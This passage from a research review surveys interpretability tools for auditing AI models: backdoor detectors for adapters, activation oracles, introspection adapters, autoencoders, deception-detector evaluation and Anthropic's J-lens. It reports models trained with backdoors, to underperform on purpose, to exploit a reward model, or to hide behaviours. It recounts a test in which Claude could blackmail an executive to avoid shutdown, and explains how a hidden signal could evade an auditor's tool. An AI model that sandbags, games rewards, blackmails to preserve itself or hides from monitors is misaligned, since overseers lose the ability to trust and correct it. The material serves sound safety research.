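*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) introduced an early detector of this kind, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (a "Trojan" is a backdoored network). According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a defender might train 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 backdoored ones with varied triggers and goals. The defender then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on a small set of queries, and adjusts the queries during the same training. The 2019 paper reports that the detector generalised to attacks missing from its training set. But the survey notes that a detector for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, doesn't work on networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

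This detector uses only outputs, so selecting with it would not be internals-based selection. Later detectors read the weights, often those of low-rank adapters. An adapter is a small add-on that developers train instead of retraining a whole language model. It changes a weight matrix W to

$$W' = W + BA$$

where B has only a few columns and A only a few rows. Doubling B and halving A leaves the update unchanged, so the same adapter can appear as many different sets of numbers. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, convert each adapter to a standard form before a network reads it. The network can then predict what the adapter does, and how well, without running the language model.

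*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler reader, a classifier fitted to 20 statistics computed from each adapter's weights. On three language models with two to three billion parameters each, it separated new poisoned adapters from benign ones with 100% accuracy. This result does not establish that the classifier would catch a poisoning method absent from its training set. The classifier also outputs only a yes or no, so a developer could not use it to discover that an adapter had learned something unexpected.

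### Readers that answer questions

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, in which a language model answers questions about another model's activations. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how they made the training data. A commercial language model writes "control prompts", each of which gives the target model some trait, such as a persona. It also writes questions about the trait, with correct answers. Researchers record the target model's activations while it processes each prompt, and the answering model learns to give the correct answers from those activations.

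Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to more varied data. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with an adapter. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers change the oracle's own activation h to

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where v is an activation from the target model. The added part has the direction of v and the size of h, so the oracle can accept activations of any size.

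The training set had about a million examples from three tasks. The first consisted of LatentQA's questions about instructions, and the second of yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, the oracle received activations from a few consecutive words and had to supply the words before or after them. This third task needs no labels, so researchers can generate unlimited examples from ordinary text. Training an oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters took only 90 hours of processor time.

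The oracle was not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, but the main tests used such models. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to help a user guess a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another group of models followed hidden instructions in a simple code. The oracle reported these instructions correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of the three tests involving secrets, the oracle matched or beat the best methods that had no access to the models' internals.

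In another test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after training on bad advice. The oracle averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the advice, such as risky investments. A higher score required detecting that something was wrong with the model. However, most of these models behaved normally outside that subject, so it is unclear whether a higher score was possible.

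More varied training data helped even when the number of examples stayed the same. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) extends this approach by using activations from several layers and text that the target model wrote. The paper predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task than predicting nearby words, but nobody has found one that scales.

### Models that describe their own changes

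Another approach is to run a fine-tuned model with an adapter that makes it describe how fine-tuning changed it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained such an adapter in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each to bring up a particular topic only after a secret three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these versions and tested it on the other 100.

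A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 by their similarity to the true topic. With the adapter, versions of a four-billion-parameter model scored 4.76 on average. Without it, they scored 1.21 when asked directly what topic they had learned. The adapter still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, although it had not been trained on such triggers.

The topic adapter failed on a different kind of change. Goel and colleagues trained other versions of the model on made-up news stories, each set based on one headline. A separate headline adapter recovered the headlines well, scoring 4.22. The topic adapter scored only 1.25 on them, and the headline adapter scored only 1.22 on the topics.

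They also trained an adapter to report the secret codes, and it got none of 100 right on any of five models. They suggest that a trigger may be harder to recover than the behaviour it releases. For example, a short program might print "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may print "yes", but finding the input that makes it do so could take an impractical amount of computation. Developers may therefore learn about a behaviour from a reader without learning when it will occur.

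Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to overcome the poor transfer with more varied examples. They built 682 models in eight categories, including models with odd habits, backdoors, harmful personas and deliberate underperformance. They first trained the adapter on correct descriptions, then rewarded it for preferring accurate descriptions to invented ones.

Training on more categories of behaviour improved results mainly within those categories. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of new behaviours from those categories that were described correctly rose from 20.5% with one training category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, a separate collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, the share of correct descriptions rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then levelled off. The adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model did better,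 correctly describing the hidden behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models, even though they had been trained not to confess.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried models that other researchers had trained in quite different ways:

| Models | Result with the adapter | What the descriptions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models that comply with harmful requests in a cipher | The top five guesses included this compliance in 57.8% of attempts | The cipher |
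| One model with 52 habits that exploit a scoring model's biases | It admitted to 16 habits, compared with 2 without the adapter | The aim of getting a high score |
| Two models that underperform on purpose | 33.0% of answers claimed underperformance, compared with 15.8% for models that don't do this | The actual subjects and conditions |

The model with 52 habits is the closest of these to a mesa-optimizer, because the habits serve a single goal. Reading out the habits is useful, but an auditor would still have to infer the goal. Similarly, in the room with the lamp, an auditor could learn that the agent presses the button often without learning whether its goal is the presses or the light.

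### False alarms and invented answers

A single answer can be weak evidence, as the figures for underperformance show. A model that underperforms on purpose is about 2.1 times as likely to output a claim of underperformance as one that doesn't. If 1% of models underperform on purpose, one such claim raises the probability that a given model does so to only about 2%. Many answers from the same model would help, but to judge whether its rate of such claims is unusually high, developers need to know how much that rate varies between harmless models. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models of the right size for comparison.

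The errors also reflect the training data. When asked about the two underperforming models, the adapter typically made claims about passwords, which came from its training examples. When asked about the original model, which had no planted behaviour, it described many behaviours from the training set. Adding harmless examples was not a simple fix. In one comparison, including a category of benign personas reduced correct descriptions of misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because they biased the adapter against reporting harm.

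Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem with oracles, which often gave wrong answers without expressing uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested whether an auditor could tell which answers to trust, using four oracles and models with secret words. Asking an oracle for a confidence number gave no useful information. If the auditor could list the possible words, the best method was to have the oracle score each one. Otherwise, the most reliable guide was how often 20 sampled answers agreed. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would usually have no list of possible answers.

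Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one network V to turn an activation into text and another network R to turn the text back into an activation. In the version that *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses, V earns a higher reward the smaller this error is:

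$$\lVert a - R(V(a))\rVert^2$$

A small error means the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation, but it may also contain falsehoods. If "a baker in Lyon" and "a baker in Paris" lead R to the same activation, training does not favor the true description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies this gap and finds that two natural changes to the training do not close it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which the descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

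These readers can work on fine-tuned models without retraining. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), readers built for four base models produced the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in twelve fine-tuned copies. But a correct word is good evidence only if it rarely appears for models with other secrets. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that most words rarely appeared when they were not the secret, but on one model "book" appeared in 40% of such descriptions. A reader that produces "book" this often will seem to do well whenever the secret is "book".

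### Telling a reading from a guess

A reader network may arrive at a correct answer by reconstructing the text that the model was processing. If it can recover "I would like to book a flight" from the activations, it can infer from that sentence alone that the user wants to travel. Researchers call this text inversion. Activation oracles are especially prone to it because much of their training consists of predicting nearby words.

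The reader then has the same problem as the maze agent with the red doors. In training, it can earn the same score by reconstructing the text as by reading the model's internal state, and the two strategies give different results only when the text doesn't contain the answer. Researchers can test which one the reader uses by asking about facts that exist only in the model's weights. They fine-tune a model on biographies of invented people, give it a prompt that contains only a person's name, and ask the reader for that person's favourite food. According to Karvonen and colleagues, LatentQA readers did not do significantly better than chance on the first version of this test.

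On the researchers' own version of the test, an untrained reader answered about 5% of questions correctly and the full oracle about 14% on three open models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but versions of it with less varied training did about as well. The fine-tuned models themselves may not have stored the facts robustly. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did hardly better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The low scores may therefore be partly due to the test.

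*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports several stricter checks on models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one, the researchers gave a model either a complete puzzle or one missing a key fact, and forced it to produce identical words at the point where they took the activations. The activations should still differ between the two versions, because earlier text influences them. But in 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions about whether information was missing. It reported missing information 59% of the time when the puzzle was complete, and it almost never identified the missing fact.

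The researchers also edited a model's earlier reasoning so that it would backtrack for a different reason. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but all eight new answers repeated a keyword from just before the activations. When asked what number the model was about to give in arithmetic problems, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12, whatever the problem. It scored at most 0.60 at detecting whether a user's preference had influenced an answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe scored 0.77, but this was on its own training data and is probably too high.

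An auditor can also run the oracle without activations. On politically sensitive facts that Chinese models lie about, the oracle did as well or better without them. It began as a copy of one of these models and already contained the facts, so its correct answers were not evidence about the model under inspection.

The tests did find some sensitivity. When researchers added a faint "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle detected it before another language model could detect any change in the text. This sensitivity may also help explain the good results on models with planted behaviours, because narrow fine-tuning can shift activations in a constant direction. A naturally formed objective might not leave such an obvious trace.

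Newer tests check whether the information is hard to obtain in other ways. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether the descriptions reveal facts such as an essay writer's native language. It also gives the model the essay and asks it the question directly, in 32 phrasings. If the model can't or won't answer from the essay but the descriptions contain the answer, copying the text is not enough to explain the result.

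Developers can restrict what the reading network receives. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, such as "explosives", and another answers questions using only that list. An auditor can check each answer against the list, which makes unsupported answers easier to spot. The second network can still guess from its general knowledge, and the concept labels can be wrong.

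### From a reader to a selector

No published experiment appears to have carried out the 2019 proposal to train a reader on many models with known objectives and then use its output to select which algorithms survive training. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt used their reader's error to change a model, but the changes targeted traits such as the sentiment of its text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes training a model so that its activations are easier to decode. Like a sparsity penalty, this would make the model more readable but wouldn't select against proxies.

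Obtaining the right examples is probably a bigger obstacle than computation, since an oracle needs little computation compared with the model it reads. The adapters learn from differences between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, but an objective that formed during the original training would be present in all of them. Shenoy and colleagues tested something similar by planting a behaviour in the base model before they trained the adapter. The adapter then reported it in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when they planted the same behaviour afterwards. A rate of 8% to 10% is far too low for a selector that has to reject individual models.

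The reader is also a learned algorithm, which brings back the regress from 2019. Building the reader from the model under inspection adds a more specific risk. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that an oracle built from a model that has learned to conceal a word has a blind spot for that word, even when it can read others. A reader built from an earlier version of the model might avoid this if the concealment was learned later.

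Automated researchers more closely resemble the other half of the 2019 proposal, the system that trains models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy while preserving general ability. Across ten kinds of failure, the best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer behavioural tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers had at most eight hours and a single attempt.

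The agents try to improve scores on safety benchmarks, and the paper's abstract mentions no measurement of weights or activations. An agent could invent a training method that uses such measurements, but benchmark scores would still determine whether the method counted as a success. The tests on new benchmarks and larger models make narrow overfitting less likely, but they also measure behaviour.

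The success also concerns failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise, where agents could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor people notice, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Designing a reader for unknown objectives is such a task. Neither the agents nor their supervisors could score the result without models whose natural objectives people already know.

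## Experiments that check the transparency tools themselves

A selector relies on a transparency tool's readings, so they need to be true, complete and predictive. Suppose a tool indicates that the maze agent ranks routes by whether they lead to a door. This reading is true if the agent uses that ranking to choose a route, and complete if nothing else, such as the colour red, affects the choice. It is predictive if the agent still heads for doors in mazes where the doors are blue. Researchers can check such claims in small networks whose behaviour on new inputs is easy to test.

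### Predicting which rule a network follows

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a controlled version of the red-door problem. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well because every string satisfied both or neither. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket, so it accepts "(())" but rejects "())(".

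All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 new strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. A network that counts brackets would accept all of these strings, while one that checks nesting would reject them. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and the rest fell in between.

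The researchers tried to predict these results from how the networks' attention heads weighted the symbols in familiar strings. A position in a string is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "())(", the only violation is at the third bracket. A head tracks violations if some threshold t separates them from the other positions:

$$a(j) \ge t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad c(j) > o(j)$$

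Here a(j) is the weight that the head gives to position j when the network reaches the end of the string, and o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to j. A head also counts as tracking violations if it does the reverse, giving high weights everywhere except at violations. Li and colleagues looked for heads that tracked violations in at least 80% of the familiar strings where this was possible.

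No single-layer network had such a head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, but only 68% of those that rejected most of the new strings had one. A developer who kept only networks with the head would get almost no counting networks, but would throw away about a third of the networks that rejected most of the new strings.

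Li and colleagues also compared the head with a predictor that takes much less compute and uses the training settings (the number of layers and heads, and the strength of weight decay). The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Information used | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, new settings |
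|---|---|---|
| Whether a head tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already trained and tested many networks with the same settings doesn't need to look inside the next one. In new settings, that experience was almost useless. The attention patterns still helped, although they ranked about one in four pairs wrongly. A company that trains a model larger than any before it is in a situation closer to the one with new settings.

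Weight decay made the nesting rule more common in networks with two layers, but made the counting rule more common in those with one or three. This complicates the case for regularisation, because the rule that weight decay favours can depend on the architecture even when the task and data stay the same.

A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model could move either the first auxiliary verb ("doesn't") or the main one ("does") to the front. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main one. Of the models with an attention head that concentrated on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in new ones. Of all the models that mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, 85% had such a head. The models differed almost only in their random starting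 weights and the order of their training data, so their settings could not have predicted which verb each would move.

### Signs that do not cause what they predict

Li and colleagues then checked whether the heads in the bracket networks carry out the nesting rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols, and sorted the networks by how their heads had behaved on the new strings. Networks whose heads concentrated on violations became worse at rejecting the strings, as expected. Networks whose heads attended to violations or non-violations depending on how the string ends became better at rejecting them. The second kind of head was therefore working against the nesting rule, even though it was an equally good sign that a network followed the rule.

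The reversal did not appear when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads of the second kind behaved differently on new strings, where they concentrated on violations. In the language models, interfering with the relevant heads had almost no effect on which verb moved.

A reading can therefore be predictive without being causally correct. This may be enough for filtering finished models, which requires only a sign that accompanies the wanted rule, but a penalty applied during training requires more. If training rewarded a network for having heads of the second kind, training could add the heads without adding the rule, and the heads might weaken the rule where it already existed.

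Researchers often test a mechanism causally by disabling it and measuring the damage on familiar inputs, but this can miss its effect on new inputs. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on new strings changed substantially. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. They suggest that networks may contain backup circuits that compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. If so, a mechanism that seems unimportant in testing may still control behaviour in deployment.

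Eighteen networks with one layer and no weight decay posed an even bigger problem for completeness. On new strings, they accepted anything that began with an opening bracket. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have given the wrong answer for half of the unacceptable ones. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. An auditor could explain everything these networks do on familiar strings and still miss the rule they use on new ones.

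Attention patterns can also mislead when researchers study one network at a time. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) examined transformers that learned to copy bracket strings. In one four-layer network with over 96% accuracy, every readable attention pattern was misleading. Information can bypass attention through other connections, so a head may appear to be copying symbols that reach the output by another route. Li and colleagues could judge how informative a pattern was because they had hundreds of networks and could test the rule each one followed. They warn that these conditions may not hold for real-world models, where individual heads may also matter less.

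### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

In other experiments, causal evidence has improved predictions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether a price lies between two limits. A model that solves this systematically should compare the price with each limit and answer yes only if it is above the lower one and below the upper one. The results of these two comparisons are the causal variables, which earlier research had located in particular directions of the model's activations.

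To test a new question, the researchers take the part of the activation that carries the variable and insert it into the model while it processes a different question of the same kind. If r₁ is the activation on the new question and r₂ the activation on the other, the model continues with

$$r = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_2 + Q^\top Q\,r_1$$

where the rows of Q are the directions that carry the variable, and I leaves an activation unchanged. Everything except the variable still comes from the other question. The researchers repeat this with many other questions and check how reliably the answer follows the inserted variable. If it does, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and they predict that its answer to the new question is correct.

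On familiar questions, methods that used causal variables did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. In the more important test, Huang and colleagues changed details that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign. On these altered questions, inserting variables beat earlier methods, including ordinary probes, by an average of 13.84% on the same kind of ranking score that Li and colleagues used.

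This method predicts whether a model will answer correctly, but it requires someone to know in advance how the model solves the task. An agent that heads for red things would compute its route without error, so a test for mistakes wouldn't reject it. To use the method on this agent, researchers would first have to find the variable that directs its search, then test whether the variable tracks redness or doors.

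### Several explanations of one network

Even a correct prediction may not identify the algorithm. The bracket networks had nearly equal accuracy in training but followed different rules. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) earlier described networks that learned different algorithms for modular addition, the task in the grokking experiments.

Researchers can also find different algorithms in a single network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether the standard tests of an explanation leave only one candidate. Two explanations are incompatible if they account for the same behaviour with different computations. For example, a network that detects when exactly one of two inputs is on might check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it might check whether either input is on while the other is off.

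Researchers experimented on small trained networks, in which they could examine many candidate explanations systematically. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any given circuit. Even strict causal criteria therefore did not identify a unique algorithm or a unique location for it in the network.

This matters if the surviving explanations make different predictions about new inputs, as they would if one involved doors and another involved red things, because the auditor's verdict would then depend on which explanation the auditor tested first. More varied inputs can eliminate some explanations, as a blue door would in the maze, but the auditor has to think of a suitable input or have a tool that can find one. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues offer another criterion, but it is unclear whether it would leave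 only one explanation.

### Autoencoders and their baselines

A more basic doubt about sparse autoencoders is whether their directions correspond to anything a network learned in training. A natural control is to apply an autoencoder to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and two co-authors reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that common automatic scores do not separate trained networks from random ones. These scores usually measure how well a label such as "legal language" predicts where a direction will be active.

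A random network may produce readable directions because its activations still depend on the words it receives. Legal documents share many words, so their activations may be similar even if the network has no concept of law. A label such as "legal text" would then describe the input accurately but give no information about what the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a paper by Heap and colleagues under that paper's earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The paper's new title shifts the criticism from autoencoders in general to the scores researchers use to judge them.

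Researchers also judge an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilds activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this measure on artificial activations made from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance (the spread of activations around their average).

An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations well without recovering the features they represent. Suppose the maze agent's network represents redness with a direction r and doors with a direction d. While all doors are red, the two always appear together as r + d. An autoencoder can reconstruct this perfectly with a single direction along that sum, which matches neither feature. An auditor might label that direction "door" and would be unable to tell from the reconstruction error that it also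 includes redness.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes some early studies that found uses for autoencoders. Researchers used them to remove bias from classifiers, find misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and stop a language model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). Each study examined one example in detail, and the methods they used for comparison varied in rigour.

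In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of autoencoders with linear probes, a demanding baseline, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts were of kinds absent from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than the probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

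*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on the directions that an autoencoder found with probes trained directly on activations, using many datasets and conditions that make probing difficult. On average, the autoencoder probes did worse than simple logistic regression in every condition. They sometimes did better on individual datasets, but the researchers could not find a way to combine both kinds of probe that consistently beat a combination of ordinary ones. Autoencoders also seemed good at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results.

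These conclusions were "substantially more negative" than those the same researchers had published a few months earlier. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe how autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until somebody worked hard on the baseline and the advantage disappeared. They had wanted autoencoders to outperform the baselines, which makes the result more credible.

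In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues replied that the negative results mostly concern concepts people already know. Someone who can collect examples of harmful prompts, for instance, can train a probe for them. An autoencoder may be more useful for discovering a concept nobody thought to look for. An auditor could use an autoencoder to raise a suspicion and a probe to investigate it. But an autoencoder that recovers less than a tenth of the true features, as in the artificial test, would be a poor basis for concluding that there is nothing to find.

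### Deception without confirmed cases

A probe for harmful prompts is comparatively easy to evaluate, because people can read a prompt and judge whether it is harmful. To measure how reliably a detector identifies strategic deception, researchers need some cases they can confidently call deceptive and others they can confidently call honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that the field currently lacks such cases.

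A model deceives strategically only if it represents the truth and gives a false impression in order to achieve something. A false answer alone doesn't establish this, because the model may be mistaken or playing a character. Researchers would have to establish it from the model's internals, using the same tools they are trying to evaluate. They can tell a model to lie and record its activations, but a detector that works on those activations may be responding to the instruction, in which case it may miss a model that deceives for its own reasons.

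Wrong labels can even make a worse detector look better. Suppose researchers label 100 false answers as deceptive, when 60 are deceptive and 40 are honest mistakes. A perfect deception detector would flag only the 60 and appear to miss 40% of the cases. A detector that flagged every false statement would get a perfect score.

Even with correct labels, researchers would need many examples. If a detector catches all of n independent cases, researchers can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 3/n of such cases. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, they would need it to catch all of about 300 confirmed examples, and those examples would have to resemble the deception expected in deployment. MacDermott's argument for using a test as a filter depends on how often misaligned models pass the test, and nobody can yet measure that rate directly for models that deceive strategically.

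Li and colleagues avoided this difficulty because 1,000 strings were enough to reveal the rule each network followed. No set of test questions would do the same for a model that behaves well whenever it is tested. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several empirical workarounds and find them valuable, but probably insufficient on their own.

### Why a clean reading does not show absence

When an auditor looks for signs of deception and finds none, how reassuring that result is depends on what the tool leaves out. The lack of confirmed cases makes it tempting to rely on such negative results.

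Suppose a typical activation has a length of 10, so its squared length is 100. A tool reconstructs a part with a squared length of 71, leaving an unexplained remainder with a squared length of 29. Now suppose that when the network could cheat undetected, it produces an extra signal of length 2 in one particular direction. The signal's squared length is only 4, so it can fit entirely inside the remainder and still determine what the network does. If a later unit multiplies the signal by 5, the result is 10, and the threshold for switching on the cheating behaviour may be only 8. The auditor sees no sign of the cheating signal whether or not it is present.

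It would be a mistake to conclude that the tool has a 71% chance of showing the signal. Suppose 10% of models contain such a signal, the tool never gives a false alarm, and q is the probability that it shows a signal that is present. After a clean reading, the probability that the model contains the signal is

$$P(\text{signal}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{0.10\,(1-q)}{0.10\,(1-q) + 0.90}$$

If q were 0.71, the probability after a clean reading would be about 3%. But in the artificial test, autoencoders that explained about 71% of the variance recovered only about 8% of the features. If the signal were no easier to recover than other features, q would be about 0.08 and the probability would be 9.3%, hardly lower than the 10% before the inspection. A developer can use a clean reading as evidence only after estimating q for that kind of signal, which for deception again requires confirmed cases.

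### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team introduced a tool that leaves an even larger share of the activations unread, but does so deliberately. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes a model to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a tiny change in an activation would change the activations in the final layer, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

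$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here h is the list of activations, t is a position in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation, the tool multiplies it by J and applies the model's last step, which gives a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary. An older tool, the logit lens, omits J. It works fairly well in late layers but often produces unreadable lists in earlier ones.

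The researchers tested whether these readings were accurate by changing the activations. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" ranked high on the list before the model answered. They replaced the "Soccer" direction with the one for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

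They then obtained a concept's full representation by asking the model to talk about the concept. The part that a few J-lens directions could express contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping just this part brought the new concept into the top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remaining 93%, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%. A small share of the variance can strongly affect what a model reports, which is another reason not to judge a tool by explained variance alone.

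These directions give an incomplete picture of a model's activations. The J-space, the part of an activation that a short list of these directions can express, never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

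An experiment showed this division by replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then answered that the passage was in French, but continued it in Spanish. It used different representations to name the language and to write in it. A proxy that training has turned into a routine could likewise affect a model's choices without appearing on the list. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar point about misaligned behaviour that becomes automatic, and do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

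The lists also contain only single tokens, so "prompt injection", the name for hidden instructions in the text a model reads, appears as two separate words that an auditor has to put together. Nor do the lists show how concepts relate. In the room with the lamp, "button", "press" and "light" might all rank high both in the agent that presses the button for the light and in the one that presses it for its own sake.

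*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. It mostly discusses parallels with theories of consciousness, but Neel Nanda reports an independent check of the J-lens. His team built one for Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, from only 25 short prompts. The tests with several languages and with misspelt words worked. Swapping words in the J-space also changed the model's reports, but only weakly.

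Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks mistakes by his team or the model's weaker abilities may be the reason. A test of two-step reasoning gave a less clear result. To complete "the capital of the country that makes champagne", a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". In Qwen, swapping the final answer changed the output more than swapping the intermediate step, so the experiment didn't show that the model was using that step. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy and the directions for "France" and "Paris" were too closely related.

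The replication also showed that the readings depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared on the list when the model read ambiguous sentences, such as lines of poetry without a title. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The results are preliminary, but Nanda suspects that models trained mainly on English contain the same concept. A J-lens would miss it in those models because no single English token expresses it.

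He was more sceptical about one of the original paper's most striking results. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the J-lens list before the model answered, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After researchers removed directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share in which it wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%.

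Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda raises a simpler possibility, that removing the directions stops the model from writing certain words, which in turn affects what it does. He still expects part of the effect to be real, because the original model did not attempt blackmail even in runs where it did not mention a test.

Nanda expects the J-lens to miss important things and to give many false positives. He recommends it for suggesting hypotheses rather than confirming them, and rates it about as useful as sparse autoencoders. When an AI auditor used different tools to investigate realistic cases, the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders. In some settings it matched natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, but it did much worse at explaining reward hacking and sudden changes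 of language. Nanda was not sure that the reference answers in this comparison were correct, because his confidence in them depended on the reliability of natural language autoencoders.

The two tools also tended to agree on when a model had recognised a test. Nanda treats this as only partial corroboration because both tools rely on how the model represents words. If that shared basis makes both miss the same signal, the second tool's reading adds nothing, as in the example of a filter whose two tests make identical mistakes.

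## Experiments that use internals during training

Researchers have also used imperfect transparency tools during training, mainly in two ways. Some identify a feature that a network shouldn't rely on and arrange the training so that the network learns its task without it. Others run a detector on a network's activations and reward or penalise the network according to the reading. People disagree about whether to train on internals at all, and these experiments provide some measurements of how often training on internals removes a problem and how often it removes only the signs of one.

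### Penalising the wrong reasons

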